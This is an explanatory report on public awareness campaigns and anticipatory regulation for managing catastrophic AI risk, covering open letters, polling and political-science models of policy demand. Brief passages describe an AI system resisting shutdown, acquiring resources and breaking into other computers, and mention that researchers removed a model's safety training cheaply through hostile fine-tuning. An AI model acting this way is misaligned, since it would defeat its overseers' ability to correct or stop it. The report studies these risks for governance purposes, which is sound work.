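# Public awareness and anticipatory regulation as strategies for managing advanced AI risk

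## What are the two strategies, and what are they meant to prevent?

Public awareness and anticipatory regulation are two strategies for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors, including systems that would outperform people at most tasks. Awareness campaigners explain the danger to the public in the hope that voters will demand action. Supporters of anticipatory regulation want governments to write rules before harm occurs. Many people pursue both strategies. Academics discussed these ideas for years with little notice, until well-known scientists and executives brought them to a much wider audience in 2023 by signing two short public texts.

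### The harms at issue

Both strategies are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, which is the chance of mass death, very large damage or lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its future. The threshold for a catastrophe is a matter of convention. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), an early survey of the field, used ten million deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of tasks.

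Misuse is the simplest route to such a disaster. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists malicious use, in which someone deliberately uses AI to cause large-scale devastation, as one of four sources of risk. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but these safeguards can be easy to remove. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* describes experiments in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it further on a few hostile examples, for as little as $200.

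People could lose control of an advanced AI system even if nobody had built it to be hostile. Extra resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a very capable system with a badly specified goal would tend to acquire resources, break into other computers and resist shutdown. Sotala and Yampolskiy, who set out this argument, add that specifying the goal well is hard because human values are complex and philosophers have found no satisfactory formal statement of them. They say people could lose control slowly, by handing over one decision after another until they can no longer replace the machines, or quickly, if a system copies or improves itself faster than anyone can respond.

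Competition between developers makes both dangers worse. The more developers there are, the more each is inclined to take a risk because somebody else will take it anyway. Sotala and Yampolskiy credit this argument to the economist James Miller. The Centre for Future Generations gives a small-scale example from 2018. Engineers at Uber disabled an emergency brake on a self-driving car because they feared it would make the car look overcautious beside its competitors, and the car killed a pedestrian.

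Markets punish some kinds of carelessness, but they may not prevent this kind. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that the benefits of most innovation tend to be foreseen, concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be unforeseen, diffuse, delayed and shared. A company that delays a product to make it safer bears the whole cost of the delay but gets only a small part of the benefit. The threat of lawsuits helps less than usual, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Some industries have competed to be safer, and *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, lists aircraft makers among them. But air crashes are visible, investigators can usually trace the cause, and the industry survives each one to learn from it, none of which is certain for the worst AI accidents.

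### What the strategies are and how they fit together

Public awareness is how much ordinary people know about a risk and understand it. It differs from both worry and action, since a person can be anxious about AI without knowing what experts fear, or understand the problem and do nothing. As a strategy, it means spreading this understanding through open letters, films, protests, press work and other means in order to change what governments or companies do.

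Anticipatory regulation means rules, or powers to make rules, that a government adopts before the harm they address has occurred. One example is a legal duty to test an AI model for dangerous abilities before release. A company's voluntary promise to run the same test does not count, because no law enforces it. Supporters disagree about how early the rules should apply. The Centre for Future Generations considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient, because by then a dangerous model already exists, and someone could steal it or release it by accident. It wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build.

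In the usual account, public awareness creates political demand, and regulation turns that demand into binding duties. Without public demand, legislators hear mostly from interested parties. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that lobbying strongly affects legislation and that many established groups would have money at stake in speeding AGI up or slowing it down. *Taking control* (2023), a set of policy proposals on extinction risk, shows the combination at an early stage. An appendix supports the proposals with polls of Americans by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy and polling group. In those polls, 83% believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 82% preferred to slow its development (8% preferred to speed it up), and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate it. The polls measure whether people agree with a statement when asked, but not the issue's salience, which is how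 high it ranks among the things people consider important, especially when they vote.

Either strategy can also work alone. Experts can advise ministers, supply technical information to officials or sit on the committees that write industry standards without involving the public. Campaigners can bypass the government and pressure companies directly. *Advanced AI Governance* lists boycotts, divestment, shareholder votes, staff walkouts, lawsuits and sit-ins as ways to do this. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that convincing governments might not be enough, because a law may fail if AI developers privately think the fears are overblown and follow only the letter of it.

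### Why act before the harm?

The case for early rules draws on two older ideas about technology. One is the pacing problem, the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. Cars are a standard example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts that manufacturers put millions of dirty cars on the road before governments began to clean them up, even though exhaust from burning fuel was a familiar kind of hazard. The law eventually caught up, but such late control succeeds only if the damage builds gradually and remains reversible, which is true of much air pollution but might not be true of AI. AI policy already has a version of this problem. Current safety tests are designed for models that finish training before release. The Centre for Future Generations points out that an AI agent that keeps learning after release could change so much that the original test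 results no longer apply to it.

The Collingridge dilemma is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who stated it in 1980. A technology is easy to steer early on, when its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming", as Collingridge put it (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). Collingridge thought nuclear power was the clearest case. Engineers could not reliably calculate in advance all the ways such a complex plant might fail. They learned a good deal from operating experience, but by then utilities had sunk enormous sums into reactors that nobody could cheaply redesign.

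The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma call for different solutions. A faster legislature would solve the pacing problem but would not help with the Collingridge dilemma, because legislators who act quickly still do not know what they are legislating against. Writers often conflate the two, and Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* presents the pacing problem as another description of the same issue of timing.

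The dilemma does not hold in its strongest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have managed new technologies well where the mechanism of harm was familiar, and also where engineers could build several layers of protection into a limited number of sites run by competent organisations. Nuclear power, despite Collingridge's fears, belongs to the second group. Control has been harder where a technology is diffuse, expansive and loosely defined. General-purpose AI is hard to classify because its uses are as diffuse as any technology's, but only a few companies can train the most capable models, so regulators have few developers of those models to oversee.

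Collingridge also advised keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and stopping any one technology from becoming too entrenched. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but engage far less with the rest of his work. His advice, applied to law, favours early rules that a government can revise over detailed ones that it cannot. It also helps to explain why anticipatory regulation includes both rules and powers to make them.

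Anticipating harm from a new technology makes most sense under four conditions, according to an essay on ethics more than law from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University: progress is rapid, discoveries could quickly reach the whole of society, outcomes could be very good or very bad, and people have some means of influencing them in advance. The essay argues that AI clearly meets all of these except the second, which is contentious. New technologies often take a long time to become useful products, but a software company can deliver a new model to billions of people in a routine update. The essay also acknowledges that forecasters of technological harm have a poor record. Some commentators predicted that AI-generated content would by itself destroy democratic institutions, and it has not.

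Timing matters for public awareness too. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a suggestion that governments might regulate only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement so striking that the public and policymakers could no longer doubt that AGI was possible. (The Soviet satellite Sputnik had that effect on American opinion about space in 1957.) But full human-level AI might follow soon afterward, and countries would need considerably longer to negotiate a treaty. If this reasoning is right, there are grounds to build public understanding before such an event.

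### From academic surveys to open letters

Calls to restrain intelligent machines go back to the nineteenth century, when the novelist Samuel Butler urged a "war to the death" against machines in general. By the early 2010s there were many proposals, which Sotala and Yampolskiy divided into action by society, outside constraints such as confining an AI system to an isolated environment, and designs that would make a system safe from within. Under action by society they considered doing nothing, fitting AGI into existing law and markets, regulating research, enhancing human abilities so that people could keep up, and giving up the technology. They did not give public persuasion its own category and mentioned it only in passing, in the Sputnik suggestion and the remark about winning over developers.

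The survey's regulatory proposals were already quite specific. Yampolskiy had proposed review boards modelled on those that oversee medical research, with responses from supervision to a complete ban. Richard Posner, an American judge, wanted a federal board to review dangerous scientific projects and forbid any that posed an undue risk to human survival. Grant Wilson outlined a treaty that would require states to regulate or temporarily prohibit a line of research once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern". The legal scholar John McGinnis argued instead that government should leave AGI development unregulated and pay for safety research.

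Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves favored regulation, though without much enthusiasm. They thought it unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. Nobody had a workable definition of dangerous AGI, and a single uncooperative country might be enough to cause a catastrophe. They supported regulation anyway because the alternative, an arms race, seemed to them one of the worst possible scenarios. They still regarded research into safe AGI as the primary solution. They considered proposals to abandon the technology unworkable, since they found no precedent for the lasting abandonment of anything so general and useful. Three years later, *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) built on their survey and devoted a section to public policy.

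The debate spread beyond academic journals in March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The letter also proposed regulation through new authorities dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large stocks of computing power, certification, and liability for harm.

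More than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) reported on it, including Elon Musk, Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute also lists Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The total later reached 31,810, but the laboratories did not pause and governments did not require them to.

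A one-sentence statement followed two months later. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, it said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to make the subject respectable. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The statement was almost purely an exercise in raising awareness, since it proposed no policy, set no deadline and did not mention who should act.

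The statement's brevity probably helped attract signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed along with Bengio, as did the chief executives of the three leading AI laboratories of the day: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, though *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers' own post, notes Meta's absence. Executives could sign the statement, unlike the pause letter, without agreeing to change anything about their companies' work.

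Campaigners' demands became stricter in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that on 22 October the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition combines the two strategies by making public opinion part of the legal test. The statement does not specify how to measure either condition.

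Its supporters were more varied than in 2023. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names Hinton and Bengio, five Nobel laureates, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, evangelical leaders and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures, and the institute's own list had 134,015 in August 2026.

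The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the 5% figure that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because people who did not support the status quo did not necessarily oppose a race.

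Even the signatories interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. But the statement would require more than an ordinary safety rule, because a developer would need the public's consent even after showing that its system was safe.

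## How is public awareness supposed to make AI safer?

Awareness campaigners expect their warnings to reduce the risk through a chain of seven steps:

1. People learn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. They worry about it.
3. They rank it high among the issues that matter to them.
4. They vote on it, or protest, donate or write to their representatives.
5. Politicians notice and respond.
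6. The legislature passes a law.
7. An agency enforces the law, companies change what they do, and the risk falls.

A public awareness campaign mainly affects what people know and, if persuasive, how much they worry. Some of that effect can be lost at each step from public concern to policy. A voter can fear AI and still choose a candidate because of food prices, and a legislator who hears from worried voters may hear more often from companies. Politicians sometimes act before an election to avoid losing it, but only if they expect voters to still care about AI when they vote.

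### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 60% of voters know about the risk, half of those are worried, 10% of the worried rank AI among their top issues, and a third of those vote or campaign on it. Multiplying these shares gives 1% of all voters. Suppose also that for every 1% of voters who act, a strong AI bill gains a 10% chance of reaching a final vote. Half of the bills that get that far pass, and the law cuts the risk of catastrophe by 40% once an agency enforces it. The expected reduction in risk is 10% × 50% × 40%, or 2%.

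| | At the start | After a campaign that raises awareness | After a campaign that raises salience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters who know of the risk | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Of those who know, share who worry | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Of the worried, share who rank AI high | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| Voters who act on it | 1% | 1.5% | 3% |
| Chance that a strong bill reaches a vote | 10% | 15% | 30% |
| Expected reduction in risk | 2% | 3% | 6% |

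Even a very successful public information campaign that raised awareness from 60% to 90% would add only one percentage point to the expected reduction in risk. If every voter knew, the total reduction would still be only 3.3%. Salience starts much lower, so it has far more room to grow.

A weak step near the end of the chain reduces the campaign's benefit even more. If the agency has too few engineers to check what companies tell it, the law might cut the risk by 4% instead of 40%. The awareness campaign would then raise the expected reduction from 0.2% to 0.3%.

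Real politics is more complicated than this. People who learn about the risk late are probably less interested in it than those who learned early, and so might worry less than the table assumes. But a good campaign could raise awareness, worry and salience together. Politicians might ignore a cause until its supporters can swing a few seats, and then respond all at once. A small group that votes on a single issue can also defeat a majority with a mild preference the other way.

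### Public demand as a thermostat

If a campaign does make people want stricter rules, that demand will not necessarily last. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compared the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops when it is warm enough. In his model,

R = P* − P

where P* is the amount of policy that the public prefers, P is the amount it already has, and R is its demand for more. Demand rises when people come to want more policy, and falls when the government supplies it. If the government overshoots, R turns negative and people ask for less. The model does not require anyone to have an exact figure in mind, only that some people want more than others.

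Wlezien tested the model on US federal spending. Since 1973, pollsters had asked Americans whether the country was spending too much, too little or about the right amount on various programmes. He subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get net support for more spending, and compared its yearly changes with changes in the funding Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. When defence funding rose by 1% after inflation, net support for more defence spending fell by about 2.7 percentage points. The equivalent drop for social programmes was only 0.18 points, and people responded to total social spending rather than to each programme's budget.

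Wlezien used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a rough measure of how threatened they felt, and found that they wanted more defence spending when dislike rose. Awareness campaigners hope for the same effect with AI. But when Americans wanted more defence spending, their support for social spending fell, which suggests that concern about one danger can reduce support for other causes.

Under this model, a modest law could reduce public demand for a strong one. On a scale from 0 (no AI rules) to 10 (very strict rules), if current rules rate 2 and the public wants 5, its demand for stricter rules is 3. If a campaign then persuades people to want 7, demand rises to 5. If the legislature responds with a modest law that raises the rules to 4, demand falls back to 3, even though the public still wants 7. A law that looked tougher than it was would reduce demand further, because people respond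 to the policy they think they have.

This may not happen with AI, because the model works only where people notice what the government does. Wlezien found that it performed less well for crime, foreign aid and space exploration, and concluded that people learned little about policy decisions in those areas. Rules for AI developers are probably at least as obscure as the space budget. If few people notice a new AI law, it will not reduce public demand for more regulation, but the politicians who passed it will get little credit.

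### Who decides when few people are watching?

Wlezien's R measures whether people want more of a policy, but not its salience, or how much they care about it. Salience matters because politicians have limited time. *Who Leads?*, a study of how legislators and the public influence each other's attention, cites earlier research showing that when more Americans name the economy, health, the environment or foreign trade as the country's most important problem, Congress tends to devote a larger share of its hearings to that issue. But many hearings never lead to a law. The Loop, a political science blog, argues that high salience is necessary but not sufficient for public opinion to influence policy.

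AI campaigners have adopted this reasoning. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that making AI a more prominent public issue would create "policy demand" for measures against its risks. Their surveys in five countries found that people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. They conclude that elites and institutions will decide AI policy unless the public mobilises, and that the technology lobby will probably get the policies it wants in the United States.

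They cite Barabas (2016) for the power of elites on obscure issues, but its findings on prominent issues are less encouraging. *Democracy's Denominator* examined hundreds of issues on the US national agenda from 1947 to 2000 and found that public opinion was mostly unrelated to policy outcomes. On highly salient issues that attracted media attention, the relationship was negative. Most other research finds that opinion has a substantial effect on policy and that salience increases it. Barabas attributes part of the disagreement to method. Many studies start with poll questions and look for matching policies, but pollsters often don't ask about the options legislators actually face, so starting from the legislative agenda gives different results. AI polling could easily have the same problem, since a majority for "regulation" is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

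Political scientists also disagree about whose opinions influence policy. One influential finding was that US policy was almost unrelated to what people on low and middle incomes wanted. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this result came from analysing only the issues on which income groups disagreed. According to Enns, that choice introduced Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in part of the data misrepresents the whole. If Enns is right, mass persuasion is a more promising strategy than the earlier finding implied.

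The evidence is firmer on what happens when the public pays no attention. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper (2012) writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He calls politics on low-salience issues "quiet politics". Governments refer such issues to expert committees, and companies appoint or employ many of the experts. Journalists also rely on businesspeople to explain technical subjects. This can all happen without bribery or even much lobbying, as long as nobody else is interested enough to object.

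Publicity makes all this harder for companies, but they have learned to campaign in public too. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business associations helped defeat a popular initiative for an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Swiss businesses lost other votes, on immigration and executive pay, even though they were united. Governments can sometimes exploit divisions between companies. After the financial crisis, large British banks each concentrated on protecting themselves once they realised that the government would impose structural reforms.

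Culpepper also finds that individual companies, including Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple, have become more important political actors than the associations that once represented business. A company that a country depends on for growth has influence even when it is unpopular. Hungary's government, for example, imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while remaining on good terms with German carmakers. Raising AI's salience should weaken the industry's influence, but perhaps not by much in a country that relies on AI for growth.

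Public attention can also fade after a law passes. Legislators usually leave the details to officials, and interest groups do much of their work at that stage, when most of the public has stopped watching. Campaigners who win a law on AI testing may still lose the argument over what counts as an adequate test.

### Policy windows and focusing events

Even a problem that gets public attention can go unsolved if the timing is wrong. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that policymaking consists of three streams: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have prepared, and the political mood. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe a policy window as an often fleeting opportunity to join the three. Most windows close before anyone uses them. Specialists who wait for public attention to draft a bill will probably be too late, so an awareness campaign needs people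 who have already worked out what to ask for.

A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible accident or incident, can create an opportunity for policy change. Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His later *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, harms a particular community, and becomes known to the public and to elites at the same time. He says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract. The setting can matter as much as the damage. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill was especially shocking because it polluted the Alaskan wilderness, and television could show the oiled wildlife to the whole country.

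Birkland stresses that an event does not guarantee policy change. It can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but advocates still need to connect it to a solution. Opponents can try to slow the process until the shock fades and people start to think about costs. People can also disagree about what an event means. The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima revived debates about nuclear power in Europe and the United States, and countries drew different conclusions from it.

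One event has already drawn public attention to AI for reasons other than catastrophic risk. Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the open letters of 2023 and a major international summit, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Legislators responding to such stories would naturally propose protections for children, which might do nothing to stop a developer from losing control of a more advanced system.

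### Risk awareness moments

Some AI governance researchers use a broader concept, the risk awareness moment, after which concern about extreme AI risks is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. An accident could cause it, but so could a book, a demonstration of a powerful model, or worry that builds gradually. The Cuban Missile Crisis may have contributed to such a moment for nuclear weapons.

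The concept is useful mainly for identifying who needs to be convinced. Convincing the leaders of the top AI companies may be enough to get those companies to agree on safety rules among themselves. A safety measure inside one company might need broad support from its staff. National regulation requires concern in the relevant parts of government, and perhaps among the public. An international treaty requires concern in several governments, including some that pay little attention to public opinion. A campaign aimed at American voters could help with US legislation but do almost nothing for a treaty that also depends on Chinese officials.

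Such a moment may never come for some groups. If AI progressed very quickly, the public might not have time to change its mind. Even people who understood the danger could fail to reduce it, because the necessary measures might take too long to set up or rival countries might not trust each other to keep an agreement. Others might decide that the benefits justify the risk. For example, someone who hopes AI will greatly extend human life, and who cares mostly about people alive today, could understand the danger and still oppose delay.

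### Ways to bypass voters

If the right audience is small, campaigners can approach it directly. Employees of AI companies are an obvious choice because the companies depend on their scarce skills. Researchers who become worried can argue for safer practices from within, refuse particular work, tell outsiders what they know, or resign, but resigning can leave decisions to colleagues who worry less.

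Investors can influence companies that need large amounts of money by making funding conditional on safety measures. But an investor who insists on slower development gives up possible profits, and the company may find a less cautious investor. Pressure from investors probably works best when many of them worry about safety or when they expect accidents to be expensive.

Legislators can learn about AI from a private briefing without waiting for their constituents to care. Politicians often misjudge what voters think, and on obscure issues they have more freedom to follow their own judgment. Kingdon listed policymakers' personal experiences among the things that can draw their attention to a problem, so one convinced committee chair might achieve more than a large advertising campaign. But companies can brief the same people, usually with more staff and money. Persuasion also may not be enough.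 According to *In a democracy, the people are supposed to get what they want*, a reply to a more recent essay by Wlezien, representatives also need incentives that outweigh competing ones, and the practical ability to act. A legislator convinced in private has little electoral reason to hold firm once lobbying begins.

### Does alarm make people build AI faster?

Critics of awareness campaigns worry that some people will respond to a warning about powerful AI by trying to build it first. Early warnings about superintelligence reached several people who later founded or funded leading AI companies, so there is some history to test this worry against.

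Eliezer Yudkowsky was one of the first writers to take superintelligent AI seriously. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky inspired a cofounder of DeepMind and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. *The end is nigh* (Alton) adds that Sam Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. But Hagey points out that Yudkowsky originally wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence and became pessimistic later, so some of his influence may have come from his enthusiasm rather than his warnings.

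OpenAI provides the clearest evidence. Before it existed, Sam Altman published an essay on why people should fear machine intelligence (*Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*). On 25 May 2015 he emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He answered "almost definitely not" and concluded that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). Altman had accepted the warning, but he proposed to compete because he did not believe that anyone could stop the technology.

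Musk later used similar reasoning to explain why he founded another AI company, xAI. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the only choices were to be "a spectator or a participant", and that he did not want one company to dominate AI. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 he said he had backed OpenAI to counterbalance Google, but acknowledged that its founding, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had accelerated the race he hoped to slow.

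The claim that warnings about AI sped up its development is partly true. Fear of AI, or of who would control it, helped to motivate the founders of at least two major companies. It is harder to show that AI would have advanced more slowly without the warnings. Google was already working on AI, the commercial rewards were enormous, and the founders had other motives. The founders also have an interest in describing their companies as a response to danger rather than a pursuit of money or power.

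The people in this history were also wealthy technologists and investors. Ordinary voters who learn about AI risk from a documentary are unlikely to start a rival to OpenAI. Today's AI industry already has plenty of money and ambition, so another public campaign would probably add few new builders. The danger of inspiring them was greater when only a handful of people took superintelligence seriously and some of them were rich.

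Governments are more worrying, because a general who is warned that AI could overpower humanity also learns that it could overpower an enemy. Altman wrote in 2023 that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm, which can be an argument for a treaty or for building superintelligence first. The hoped-for "AGI Sputnik" could also prompt either response. After the original Sputnik, the United States raced the Soviet Union into space rather than trying to restrain rocketry.

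Supporters of awareness can reply that the details of the message matter. If people hear only that AI will be powerful, they have a reason to race. If they also believe that nobody knows how to control it, winning becomes much less attractive, because the winner would suffer from the catastrophe too. This argument is sound, but it may not persuade leaders who trust their own engineers more than their rivals'. Altman's email also suggests that people who fear AI may still compete to build it if they think restraint is impossible, so campaigners need to offer a believable way to stop as well as a reason to.

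### Could the issue divide the parties or lose its force?

Greater public concern about AI can turn broad but shallow agreement into a partisan fight. While few people care about AI, a politician gains little by opposing regulation. Once it becomes a major issue, parties have a reason to take different positions, and their supporters may follow. Where one party can block legislation, 60% support in each party may be more useful than 90% in one and 30% in the other, even though the average is the same. American states have been more likely to match certain health and immigration policies to public opinion when the majority was large.

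A noisy populist campaign against technology companies and their "elites" could also damage the credibility of scientists who warn about AI. Culpepper observes that populist attacks on experts deprive business of one of its main sources of influence, and these scientists depend on the same respect for expertise.

Research on the thermostat model offers some reassurance. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien told the Niskanen Center, a US think tank, that the public as a whole still adjusts its preferences as policy changes, despite polarisation. Their evidence was about government spending, which voters have argued about for generations, but opinions on AI may be less settled. Campaigners can also try to prevent a partisan split by recruiting from both sides, as the Future of Life Institute did when it persuaded Steve Bannon and Susan Rice to sign the same statement on superintelligence. Support from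 both sides makes it harder to portray a cause as one party's, but party leaders can still claim it.

Alarm may also wear off. Birkland draws on Anthony Downs's 1972 description of the "issue attention cycle", in which people go through a period of "alarmed discovery" and then begin to realise what a solution would cost. When campaigners predict a disaster by a certain date, they face the added risk that each year without one makes their next warning less believable. Vague predictions avoid this problem, but they give people less reason to act now. Successful prevention also looks much like a false alarm, because the predicted disaster doesn't happen in either case.

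The record up to late 2025 does not look like fatigue, however. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control of AI had held steady at around 60% in various polls, but three years of prominent warnings had failed to produce mass mobilisation. Few people treated the worry as a political priority, so the weak link in the causal chain was salience. Repeating the same warning would not have done much to raise salience among people who were already convinced.

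A law passed while public attention is high can remain in force after most voters lose interest, if it creates an agency with its own budget and powers. Campaigners therefore may not need to keep people alarmed for decades. The content of the first law is especially important because the public may not demand a second one for years.

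## How aware and how worried is the public?

Polls on AI measure four different things, so their results can look contradictory. In 2026 polls, a quarter, a third or three-quarters of Americans regarded AI as a threat to human survival, depending on the question, but only about one in a hundred named technology as the country's most important problem.

Unprompted awareness is the share of people who bring up a risk before anyone mentions it. Prompted concern is the share who say they worry about the risk after a pollster describes it. Support for regulation is the share who agree that the government should act. Salience is how important people consider the issue compared with others. Campaigners often quote prompted concern and support for regulation, which produce the largest numbers, but salience probably matters more for policy.

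### Unprompted awareness

The longest series on unprompted awareness comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make such risks better known. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains the method. Respondents list three events, from most to least probable, that they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. They count as aware if they list AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not if they list only "technology". Each survey covers about 300 American adults recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies.

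| Survey | Share who named AI | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points |

The margins of error are based on the sample size and assume a random sample, which Prolific does not provide, so the true uncertainty is larger. Even so, chance would rarely produce a ten-point rise in eight months. The small increase between 2023 and 2024 could easily be noise. Awareness grew by less than half a point a month between April 2024 and December 2025. In 2026 it grew by a little over one point a month, about as fast as in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar comparison but calls it speculative because there are so few surveys.

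The Observatory acknowledges that some participants did not take the questions seriously or contradicted themselves, and it does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself. It has more confidence in the upward trend, which it thinks may be due to faster AI progress and heavy media coverage of "rogue AI" in the summer of 2026.

The question can also misclassify people. It counts someone as unaware if they think AI could end humanity but consider nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid more probable, and as aware if they write "robots" because of a film. People can also name AI as a danger without understanding it, and Americans' understanding of AI seems poor. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 59% of 5,154 adults surveyed online in July 2026 said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late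 2024. But when respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got only 48% right on average. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

### Prompted concern

Many more people express worry when a pollster names the danger. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 25% had little or no concern.

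This 73% and the Observatory's 34% can both be right. The Observatory's respondents had to think of AI themselves and could give only three answers, while Quinnipiac named the risk and asked how concerned people were about it. Quinnipiac's phrase "could potentially" also covers unlikely outcomes. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of destroying humanity can reasonably be somewhat concerned and still not list it among the three most probable causes of extinction.

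If everyone who names AI unprompted also worries about it when asked, then a little under half of the people who worry about AI already had the danger in mind before being asked. This estimate is rough because the two organisations surveyed different samples. A stricter question gives a lower figure, even with a prompt. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

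Extinction is one of several AI risks that worry people, and not the main one. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026), found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but also found concern about jobs and optimism about scientific advances. In *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, Minnesota truck driver Ron Theusch said his main concern was jobs. He also mentioned the film *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

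The same report covers a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, using a panel that it recruits by random sampling. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Of those interviewed, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

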